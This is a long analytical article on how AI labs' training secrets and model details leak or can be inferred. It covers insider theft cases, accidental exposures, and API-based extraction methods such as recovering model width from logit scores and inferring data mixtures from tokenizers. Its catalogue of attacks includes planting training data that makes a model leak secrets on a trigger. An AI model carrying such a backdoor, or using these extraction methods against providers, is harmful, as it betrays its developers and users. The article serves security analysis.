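Developers have tended to omit such facts from their filings. In its August review, the AI Accountability Lab found that none of the data sources then at issue in AI lawsuits appeared in the summaries. Reddit, for example, had sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and Anthropic's filings didn't mention the site. Anthropic's filing for Opus 5 has one line about printed books: "A portion of the data corpus comes from acquired physical texts." This may refer to the millions of books that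 had their bindings cut off, but a reader who hadn't followed the lawsuit over them would be unlikely to guess that.

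## Documented leaks and thefts

The facts about Anthropic's books came out lawfully, through a court. Other information has left AI companies without their permission, and RAND's researchers tried to list the ways this could happen. Of the 44 attack techniques that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, 38 come from RAND's earlier study of how to protect weights. They added six that apply specifically to ideas:

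- former employees who take knowledge with them;
- elicitation, in which someone steers a friendly conversation towards technical secrets;
- cameras or microphones aimed at a building from outside;
- recording devices hidden inside it;
- shoulder surfing, or reading someone's screen in person;
- planting training data that makes a model copy out secrets when it meets a trigger.

The researchers also sorted attackers into five classes. The weakest is roughly one person with some security knowledge, a few days and $1,000. The strongest is a state that can put a thousand specialists and up to $1 billion into a single operation. The experts they consulted thought several techniques would work even for the weakest class, including exploiting exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These attacks succeed mostly because the defender made a mistake.

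The experts worried most about human intelligence, the espionage term for getting information from people. They also saw a major risk in staff giving information away by accident, for instance in a conference talk or over dinner.

These findings rest on the opinions of 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed remotely. The experts answered yes or no to whether each attack was feasible, and the researchers converted the totals into a five-point score. A high score means that most of the experts thought an attack could work. The score doesn't measure how often the attack happens.

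The group included three specialists in human intelligence attacks, who might be expected to take such attacks seriously, but only one person whose listed expertise was AI research. The researchers warn that their catalogue isn't exhaustive, and many of their examples come from outside AI. To illustrate surveillance from outside a building, they cite American drug agents who in 1980 used a telescope to read labels in a flat across the street. They give no example of elicitation at an AI lab.

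The public cases are a useful check on these opinions, though a small one.

### Accidental exposure

In March 2026 Anthropic exposed internal material twice within a week. In the first incident, the system that stores files for its website made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, and anyone who knew how to query the system could retrieve files without logging in. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reported that close to 3,000 unpublished files were accessible. Fortune had asked Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, to review them.

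One file was a draft announcement of a model that Anthropic called both Mythos and Capybara. The draft described a new tier of models that were larger, more capable and more expensive than Opus, then Anthropic's top tier. Anthropic closed off access to the files after Fortune contacted it on 26 March. It blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said the files did not involve its AI systems, customer data or core infrastructure.

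Competitors learned that Anthropic had trained a larger model and considered it a big improvement. That could have encouraged a lab unsure whether larger models were still worth the money. But the reported contents included no parameter count, training data or recipe, and Anthropic was preparing to announce the model anyway.

The second incident exposed the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Companies that distribute such tools usually scramble the code to make it hard to read. On 30 March Anthropic published a version that included a source map, a file that lets anyone reverse the scrambling. Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain start-up, found the file and posted the code on X, according to *Inside Claude Code*. The code ran to more than 512,000 lines. Anthropic removed that version, but people had already made more than 40,000 copies.

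Anthropic confirmed the leak and again called it human error. It said the release exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, reported that the model's weights had not leaked either. This was at least the second such leak, because an early version of Claude Code had exposed its original code in a similar way in February 2025.

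The leak exposed the harness, the software that surrounds the model, gives it instructions and lets it use other programs. Part of Claude Code's ability comes from the harness, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count harnesses among inference and deployment insights, so by RAND's definition Anthropic leaked algorithmic insights. It did not leak training lessons, since a harness works with a model that has already been trained. Anthropic had already been sending the code to every customer in scrambled form, so a patient engineer could probably have worked out some of it before the leak.

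Neither incident required an attacker. In RAND's catalogue, both fall under incorrect configuration, one of the weaknesses that the experts thought even amateurs could exploit.

### Partners and approved users

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to the files. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process. It asked websites to take down copies but kept giving approved researchers access.

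This leak exposed almost nothing except the weights. Meta had already published a paper with the models' dimensions, the main training settings and the share of the training text from each source. A competitor with enough chips could have learned more from the paper than from the files. The leak most helped people who could run a model but couldn't afford to train one, and hobbyists soon had LLaMA working on ordinary laptops.

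A model from Mistral, a French lab, leaked in a similar way. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model named Miqu to Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's best commercial model. On 31 January Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model. The leaked copy carried a watermark and was quantised, meaning its weights had been rounded to save memory. Mensch suggested in a comment on the model's page that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral, but the company didn't demand the model's removal.

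When Mensch confirmed the leak, he also revealed that Mistral had built the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2, so that the company could start working with customers quickly. This was probably more interesting to a competitor than the rounded weights, because it showed how a young lab had brought a strong product to market without training from scratch. It counts here as a disclosure because Mensch chose to reveal it, though he might not have without the leak.

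The third case involved training documents. Scale AI hires contractors to write and grade examples that developers use in post-training. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale had kept thousands of pages of project material in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The clients included Google, Meta and xAI. Some files were instruction manuals, marked confidential, for improving Google's chatbot Bard, and others described xAI's efforts to make its chatbot better at conversation. Scale said it was investigating and stopped users from sharing documents publicly.

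Such manuals show what a developer wants from a good answer and where its model performs badly, but not how the developer used the contractors' work to improve the model. Google had also replaced Bard with Gemini by then, so the Bard manuals were out of date. Still, a contractor that works for several labs is an unusually good target, because one careless setting can expose all of its clients.

### Numbers in Microsoft's papers

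In October 2023, a Microsoft paper on CodeFusion, a system that writes computer code, listed ChatGPT's model in a table as having 20 billion parameters. OpenAI had withheld the model's size. Because Microsoft has worked closely with OpenAI for years, many people took this for a slip by someone with inside knowledge.

The researchers then withdrew the paper, saying they had taken the number from a press article without citing it and had no direct knowledge of ChatGPT's size. If that is true, nothing leaked. Nobody has produced evidence that the number came from OpenAI, though the researchers might have had a reason to give this explanation even if it were false.

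In December 2024 a second paper, written by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington about detecting errors in medical notes, listed sizes for several OpenAI and Anthropic models. The paper described most of the figures as estimates, but news sites presented them as a possible leak.

Both papers show how a guess can gain credibility. A number appears in an article, a researcher at a well-connected company copies it into a table, and other people then cite the table as evidence for the number. Even if the figures were right, competitors would have learned something about architecture but nothing about how OpenAI or Anthropic trained the models.

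### The theft of Google's supercomputer designs

The best-documented insider theft was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account. According to the original indictment, he copied text from Google's files into a note-taking program on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Google discovered the uploads in December 2023, according to the same indictment.

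The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* summarises the evidence from the engineer's trial. In 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was founding his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

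In March 2024, prosecutors charged him with four counts of trade secret theft. They later expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the accused intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. A jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026.

In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions, but the theft convictions stand. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that he would benefit the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

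Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine.

In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Articles published before August 2026 often call him a convicted spy, which is no longer correct.

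The files he took described Google's custom processors, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. News reports commonly call them "AI secrets", and the Justice Department writes of the "architecture" of Google's systems, meaning its chips and data centres. A company training large models could use this knowledge. But the government's description of the stolen secrets includes no language model's design, training data or recipe, so the case is little evidence of how well Google protects those.

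Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the risk from former employees with what is evidently the Ding case, though they don't name him. The example fits awkwardly because he took the files while he still worked for Google. There is no equally clear example of the harder problem they have in mind, an employee who leaves with only what she remembers.

### xAI's lawsuits

xAI believes that it has such an example, or something close to it. On 28 August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, who had helped to develop its chatbot Grok. The company alleges that he uploaded confidential data to personal storage on 25 July, three days before he resigned, PPC Land reported. He had by then accepted a job at OpenAI and sold $7 million of xAI stock, according to the complaint as summarised by Reuters (2025). xAI accuses him of taking its "entire code base".

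Li denies wrongdoing. On 2 September 2025 Judge Rita Lin barred him from discussing generative AI with anyone at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed that he no longer held any of its confidential information. This was a temporary order to prevent harm while the case went on, not a finding that he had stolen anything. His lawyer had conceded that the court would issue such an order but worried that parts of it might force Li to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). Li's electronics had already been seized.

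In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff to obtain source code and other secrets. Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" but to eight employees who had left for OpenAI around the same time, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

xAI tried again with a narrower claim, which is more relevant to training lessons than anything else in the public record. It focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and other post-training techniques, that Li understood them, and that OpenAI wanted to know how xAI had built Grok 4.

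Lin dismissed this version too, on 15 June 2026, and did not allow xAI to file another. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), she found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. She wrote that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, and that a different ruling could make them liable whenever they did. OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets.

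The ruling clears OpenAI of xAI's claims but doesn't establish what Li said in the presentation. Lin described the conversation as routine, though it is also the kind that worried RAND's experts. A candidate who wants the job has good reason to explain what worked at his last company, and he may reveal a secret even if the interviewer doesn't ask for one. Courts can punish an engineer for copying files much more easily than for saying too much in an interview.

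### The break-in at OpenAI's forum

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The New York Times reported this in July 2024, citing two people familiar with the incident. According to the newspaper, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

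OpenAI's executives told staff about the hack at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They decided not to tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They believed he was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they didn't inform the FBI either.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, later sent the board a memo arguing that the company wasn't doing enough to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. He said the dismissal was politically motivated, while the company said the memo wasn't the reason. In response to his criticism, OpenAI confirmed the break-in, saying it had dealt with the incident and told its board about it before he joined.

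No one has published what the hacker read. The forum could have contained details useful to a competitor, such as which experiments had failed or how someone had fixed a problem in a training run, or it could have been mostly general discussion and links to papers. The newspaper's sources mentioned details about the design of OpenAI's technology, which suggests at least some technical content. It isn't known whether the hacker passed any of it on.

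### The account of GPT-4's architecture

In July 2023, four months after OpenAI's sparse GPT-4 report, the chip industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis published a long article for subscribers that claimed to fill in the missing details. It covered the number of parameters and experts, the amount of training text, the chips and the cost. It also gave reasons for some of OpenAI's design choices, which would count as training lessons if accurate. Other people soon spread the main points on Twitter.

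OpenAI has never confirmed the article. The authors didn't identify their sources, so outsiders can't tell how much people at OpenAI leaked and how much the authors calculated from what they knew about chips.

The headline number has some support. In March 2024 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said in a speech that OpenAI's latest model had about 1.8 trillion parameters, the same total that had been circulating since the previous summer. Nvidia supplies OpenAI's chips, so Huang could well have known, but he could also have been repeating that figure. Huang didn't address the article's other claims, which could be wrong even if the total is right.

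### What the cases exposed

The table lists a case as confirmed if the company acknowledged it, a court established it or a technical comparison proved it. It leaves out distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's answers. It also leaves out OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October 2026, because outsiders don't know what the researchers shared.

| Case | What got out | Status | Training lessons? |
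|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, March 2023 | weights | confirmed | no |
| OpenAI's forum, early 2023 | staff discussions of technology | confirmed; contents unknown | possibly |
| GPT-4 article, July 2023 | claims about architecture, data and cost | unconfirmed | some, if accurate |
| Microsoft papers, 2023 and 2024 | parameter counts | authors say they had no inside knowledge or were estimating | no |
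| Miqu, January 2024 | weights | confirmed | no |
| Ding, 2022 to 2023 | chip designs and supercomputer software | theft proved in court; appeal pending | indirectly |
| Scale AI, June 2025 | instructions for contractors | confirmed by Scale | yes, limited |
| xAI v. Li, 2025 | allegedly the whole code base | alleged; Li denies wrongdoing | alleged |
| xAI v. OpenAI, 2025 to 2026 | allegedly source code and post-training methods | dismissed | none established |
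| Anthropic's draft, March 2026 | plans for a new model | confirmed | no |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | product code | confirmed | no |

Seven of the eleven cases are confirmed. Two exposed weights, two exposed Anthropic's products or plans, and one exposed chips and the software that runs them. Only the Scale documents clearly contained guidance on how to train a language model, and they covered one small part of the process. No confirmed case made public a frontier lab's pretraining recipe, scaling results or record of failed experiments.

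The seven cases partly match what RAND's experts would have predicted. Most involved carelessness or trusted people, but none of the confirmed cases involved elicitation or a recruited spy. Two resulted from Anthropic's mistakes and one from a contractor's sharing settings. In another three, someone apparently passed on or stole material they were allowed to see. Only the OpenAI forum case clearly involved an outsider breaking in.

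Training lessons may leak more often than the public record shows. Weights and source code tend to become public because people post them for others to use, but a researcher who learns a rival's trick in conversation has no reason to announce it. The forum break-in, the confirmed case most likely to have exposed such lessons at a leading lab, stayed out of the news for more than a year, and the public learned of it only because two people talked to a reporter.

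## What outsiders can work out from a released model

A lab's product can reveal information about the model even if nothing is stolen or released by accident. Users can see the model's answers, how quickly they arrive and what they cost. Some developers publish the tokenizer so that customers can estimate their bills, and some interfaces return numerical scores for the tokens the model considered. All of these depend on how the developer built the model, and outsiders have used them to reconstruct details that labs withhold.

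### Width from output scores

Before a language model outputs its next token, it condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers called the hidden vector, where h is the model's width. The final layer then calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary, and each score is a weighted sum of the h numbers.

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and a width of 2,880 (Miyashita, 2026, *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*). The scores for all 201,088 tokens depend on only 2,880 numbers, so they can't all vary independently.

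A toy model shows why this reveals the width. Suppose its width is 2 and its vocabulary has four tokens. For a hidden vector (x, y), the final layer gives the tokens the scores x, y, x + y and 2x − y.

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Scores (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| B | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| C | (5, 0) | 5, 0, 5, 10 |

An outsider sees only the last column, but she can work out that the scores for C are exactly twice the scores for A, minus the scores for B. Four unrelated numbers would almost never fit such a pattern. Any other prompt she tries will also give a combination of A and B, so she can conclude that the width is 2.

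In general, if she stacks n lists of scores into a matrix, its rank (the number of lists that aren't combinations of the others) is at most h. With more than h varied prompts, the rank normally equals h. Small rounding errors in real scores can push the computed rank above h, so researchers calculate the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction, and look for the point where these suddenly drop almost to zero.

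Two teams published this method in March 2024. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) first tried it on open models whose widths they could check. They got 2,047 for a model with a width of 2,048, and 757 for the smallest GPT-2, which has a width of 768. They found that this GPT-2 model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose, a feature called logit bias. The team could piece together the full list of scores by pushing different tokens into the top five. OpenAI gave them permission to try this on five of its models.

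| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | unpublished at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | unpublished at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The team recovered the final layers of ada and babbage almost exactly, apart from a mathematical transformation that can't be determined from the outputs, and then deleted the data.

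The other team had no such confirmation. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) collected nearly 6,000 lists of scores from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo and found the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and a few hundred corrupted lists would have inflated the count. The tradition is weak evidence, since neither babbage-002 nor gpt-oss-120b has a power-of-two width.

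An outsider can't work out how many parameters a model has from its width alone. Finlayson and colleagues noted that most known models with a width of 4,096 have about 7 billion parameters, but a mixture of experts with the same width could have many more. The final layer is also only a small part of a model, with about 579 million parameters in gpt-oss-120b, or roughly half a percent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer, and the final layer wouldn't give a competitor the training recipe.

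After Carlini's team warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The attack costs about ten times as much if customers can't use logit bias and see probabilities in the same request. A provider could also mislead outsiders by adding fake dimensions to a model. The team showed it could make the smallest GPT-2 look 1,024 wide this way.

These restrictions also affect honest customers, some of whom use logit bias to stop a model from producing unwanted words. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that the pattern in a model's scores works like a signature, which customers could use to detect unannounced changes to the model. They thought providers should consider leaving the method available for that reason.

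### Attention design from response time

Even when an interface returns only text, users can measure how long the model takes to respond. With full attention, each token attends to every token before it, so doubling the length of a prompt roughly quadruples the attention computation. Designs that limit attention, such as the sliding windows in Gemma 4, avoid most of this increase.

In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI used this difference to compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, whose attention designs are secret. It sent 262 prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens, told the models to reply with one word, and timed how long the word took to arrive. It then fitted the curve

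T = α + βx + γx²

where T is the delay in seconds and x the length of the prompt in millions of tokens. A γ well above zero suggests a lot of full attention.

For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, γ was about 10.4. Adding 10,000 tokens delayed the answer by 0.14 seconds when the prompt was 100,000 tokens long and by 0.32 seconds when it was a million. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, γ was indistinguishable from zero, and the same addition delayed the answer by about 0.13 seconds at either length. The measurements for Claude Opus 5 were much noisier. They fit a straight line, but they are too uncertain to rule out curvature like that of GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model.

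Epoch AI later found that GPT-6 Astra also has a strong quadratic component. In GPT-6.1 Sol, γ was 59% lower than in GPT-6 Sol, so OpenAI probably changed something important between the two versions.

This is useful to a competitor, who learns that Anthropic has apparently found a way to process long prompts with much less computation while keeping Sonnet good enough to sell. But several designs could produce the same straight line, including sliding windows, sparse attention and mixtures of different layers. The competitor would still have to find one that works and train a model with it.

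### Size from price and speed

To produce each token, the chips have to read the model's active parameters from memory and calculate with them. A larger model is therefore slower or needs more chips, and the developer usually charges more for it.

In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an Epoch AI newsletter, Erdil (2024) applied this reasoning to GPT-4o. OpenAI served it at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at 55 tokens per second at most and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil calculated how fast and how cheaply OpenAI could serve scaled-down versions of GPT-4, assuming that a chip costs $3 an hour. From GPT-4o's speed and price, Erdil estimated that it had around 200 billion parameters, about an eighth as many as GPT-4.

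Erdil warned that his estimate of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o could easily be off by a factor of two, which gives a range of 100 to 400 billion. The uncertainty is probably greater, because he started from 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4, a figure OpenAI has never confirmed. If GPT-4 was half that size, the estimate for GPT-4o would also halve.

As with Claude Fable 5.2, outsiders can also mistake the effects of a thinner profit margin or better software for signs of a smaller model. DeepSeek nearly doubled V3's speed by predicting extra tokens, so someone who knew only its speed might have concluded that it had far fewer parameters than it does. Outsiders also don't know how many customers' requests a lab processes at once.

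### Size from obscure facts

A newer method avoids these problems by testing how much factual knowledge a model stores. A model can solve a new mathematics problem by reasoning, but it can't deduce the year a small museum opened. It has to store that fact in its weights, and experiments suggest that a model can store only about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and put them to 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Some questions ask for founding dates, and others ask for a little-known computer scientist's field and one real example of her work. The share of correct answers rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of a model's size, so someone who knows a closed model's score can estimate its size.

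Li tested the method by estimating each open model's size from the others. Of these estimates, 72% were within a factor of two of the actual size and 86% were within a factor of three. The 90% prediction interval extends about threefold in either direction, so for an estimate of 1 trillion parameters it runs from about 330 billion to 3 trillion. Erdil claims greater precision for his method. The advantage of Li's method is that its errors have different causes, since a model's knowledge doesn't depend on its price or on the chips that run it.

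In a mixture of experts, speed depends mostly on the number of active parameters, while Li found that the total number predicts factual knowledge better. A lab's competitors could in principle combine the two methods to estimate how sparse its model is, but with errors this large, the ratio of active to total parameters would be very rough.

A model that refuses to answer when it is unsure will also look smaller than it is. Early figures from Li's project put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 9.7 trillion parameters. Digital Applied's comparison lists a rumoured total of about 1.8 trillion for the same model. Even if the first figure were off by a factor of three, the two would still differ, so at least one is probably wrong.

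### Data mixture from a tokenizer

Most developers build their tokenizers with byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts with single bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a sample of text, and merges it into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary is large enough. The resulting tokenizer includes a list of merges in the order the algorithm made them.

That order contains information about the text. Suppose the sample was a mixture of English and computer code. In every thousand pairs, "t" followed by "h" occurs 30 times in English and twice in code, while a semicolon followed by a new line never occurs in English and occurs 20 times in code. If the algorithm merged the semicolon pair first, that pair must have been at least as common in the mixture. With a as the share of English,

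20(1 − a) ≥ 30a + 2(1 − a)

so English made up at most 37.5% of the sample. Each merge adds more conditions of this kind, and thousands of them together leave little room for doubt.

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, turned this into a practical method that needs only the merge list and sample text for each category being measured. They tested it on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. With ten languages, the typical error was about a hundredth of a percentage point. The error rose to nearly two percentage points when the sample text came from Wikipedia but the tokenizer had been trained on general web pages. This second test is more realistic because outsiders never have a lab's own text to compare with.

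They then applied the method to commercial tokenizers:

- GPT-2's training text was 99% English, which matches OpenAI's description of it.
- GPT-3.5's was 63% code. OpenAI reused this tokenizer for GPT-4.
- GPT-4o's was 39% non-English.
- The tokenizer for Claude 1 and 2 had learned from about 58% code and 17% books.

About a year later, the court order in the authors' lawsuit against Anthropic showed that the company had collected millions of books before it released Claude.

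These figures describe the text that trained the tokenizer, which may differ from the text that trained the model. Meta's first LLaMA is one of the few models for which outsiders can compare the two. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the model's training data, but Hayase and colleagues estimated 23% for the tokenizer's. They suspect that Meta used a different mixture for each. Developers also borrow from each other's tokenizers. Meta copied the first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer from GPT-3.5's, so most of Llama 3's merges reflect OpenAI's choices.

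A lab can easily withhold this information. Anthropic did not release the tokenizer for Claude 3. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) shows that a model can run without its merge list, so a developer could publish only the vocabulary. The developer would also need to shuffle the token numbers, because they often follow the order of the merges. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) found that GPT-2's higher-numbered tokens tend to be rarer in a large collection of web text.

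### Traces of training data in gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The model card says OpenAI trained them on trillions of tokens "with a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge" and filtered out some hazardous material, but it doesn't name the sources.

The models' tokenizer is an extended version of GPT-4o's. More than 90 of the 100 longest Chinese tokens in GPT-4o's tokenizer came from spam websites, and many were phrases about pornography and gambling, according to Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem*. This shows that OpenAI didn't carefully clean the text it used to build the tokenizer, but not that it later trained the models on the same pages.

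People investigated that second question by looking at how the models handle those tokens. If a token never appears in training, a model doesn't learn what it means. GPT-5, which uses nearly the same tokenizer as gpt-oss, could reliably translate only some of the spam phrases. It had probably seen those in training, perhaps on the websites themselves or in lists of words that programmers use to block spam, but a correct translation doesn't show which.

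Miyashita examined the weights of gpt-oss-120b directly and found groups of tokens that the final layer treats alike. One group consisted of software terms such as "Dependencies" and "Errors", another of words from formal specifications, and two more of Chinese characters. These groups fit OpenAI's description but add little to it.

In the same analysis of Google's small Gemma 2 model, the most closely related group consisted of English words in the spelling of books printed before the nineteenth century, with the long s that looks like an f. Miyashita concludes that Google trained the model on a large volume of digitised old books. Google probably did use some, because the tokens had to come from somewhere, but the group's prominence is poor evidence of how many. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* notes that many of the tokens with the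 largest weights in GPT-2's final layer are very rare. The old spellings in Gemma 2 could therefore stand out because they were rare in its training data.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that access to a model's weights can reveal some of the algorithmic innovations behind it. The gpt-oss analyses suggest that weights reveal much less about training data. The analyses found traces of particular kinds of text, but no proportions, list of sources or filtering rules.

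### Distillation

A competitor can also train its own model to imitate a released one by using the released model's answers, without finding out how that model works. This is called distillation. Labs also do it with their own models, and Erdil thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably made GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet partly by distilling larger ones. The simplest method is to train the smaller model on good answers written by the larger one. More complex methods need the larger model's internal numbers, which an outsider doesn't have.

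Through distillation, a student model learns how the teacher structures an argument, uses tools or fixes a program, at least on tasks like those in the examples. This lets the student's developer skip some of the development work, but it doesn't reveal the teacher's architecture, data mixture, training settings or scoring system. For example, DeepSeek withheld the 1.5 million worked examples that it used in V3's post-training, but a competitor could use V3 to generate new ones. The competitor would still have to pretrain a capable model first.

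Labs have an incentive to hide a model's reasoning because it is better training material for competitors than a short answer. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it cited competitive advantage as one reason for not showing users the raw reasoning.

In February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was still distilling American models and that people linked to the company had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Later that month Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of the prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer, and others asked it to grade answers.

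If the figures are right, the copying mattered much more to some labs than to others. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges equal only a tenth of the worked examples it used for V3, though they could still have helped with a particular skill. MiniMax's 13 million would be enough for a large part of a model's post-training. The requests for grades come closest to a lesson in training, because a competitor can use Claude's judgements as the reward in its own reinforcement learning. Even so, the competitor would learn Claude's preferences but not how Anthropic trained them.

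DeepSeek had already answered an earlier version of the accusation when *Nature* reviewed its R1 paper in 2025. It told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although its web data contained some answers from those models. Elon Musk responded to Anthropic's statement by accusing Anthropic of stealing training data itself, referring to Anthropic's settlement with authors. His point about consistency is fair, but it doesn't bear on whether the three labs did what Anthropic alleges.

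Outsiders can compare the models, though they can't check the account records behind the accusations. Li proposes comparing wrong answers to obscure questions. Two models may both give the right date for a museum's opening because the same page was in their training data, but if they repeatedly give the same made-up date, they probably have some training in common. The test is better at showing that models share weights than at proving distillation, since two labs that collected the same AI-written web pages could also end up with models that make the same mistakes.

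## How leaks are found, and what finding none means

People who suspect distillation can query both models, but anyone checking whether a lab's methods have leaked has to search public sources for signs of it. The search needs a written procedure so that two people who examine the same lab's record reach the same answer.

### A search that someone else could repeat

The searcher starts by listing the lab's flagship models, including version numbers and any code names that have become public. She then sets a search period that begins a year or two before each release, because the lab worked out most of its methods before releasing the model. She also needs to record when any leaked information left the lab and when the public learned of it. The break-in at OpenAI's forum happened in early 2023, but a search at the end of that year would have found no report of it.

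Next, she searches every type of source for each name combined with the same few words, such as "leak", "stolen", "breach" and "trade secret". For Chinese labs and rivals, she also needs to search in Chinese. She records each query, its date and how many results she read, even when she found nothing, and saves copies of important pages in case someone deletes them.

| Source | What searchers tend to find | What they tend to miss |
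|---|---|---|
| Press | break-ins and disputes that someone described to a reporter | leaks that nobody involved wants known |
| Court dockets and indictments | copied files, often with dates and methods | private settlements, sealed details, secrets passed on in conversation |
| Securities filings | serious cyberattacks on listed companies | most incidents at private labs, ideas that leave with staff |
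| Code and model repositories | weights and source code that someone posted | anything shared privately |
| Partners' papers and talks | stray figures from suppliers and investors | where the figures came from |
| Forums | the first links to leaked files | whether the person posting knows anything |
| The lab's own notices | accidents that affected customers or became public anyway | incidents that the lab can keep to itself |

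Securities filings are of limited use for finding leaks. Since December 2023, companies listed in the United States have generally had to report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. A large company could decide that the theft of a training recipe doesn't meet that test, and the rule doesn't cover leaks that involve no cyberattack, such as an engineer describing the recipe in a job interview.

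A lab can also report an incident without telling the public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that formal incident reports usually go one way, from a company to an authority. The forum, an industry body, also runs a private channel where Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI can warn each other of threats, including attempts to access models without authorisation. Six companies and a regulator could therefore know about an attempted theft that a search of public sources would miss.

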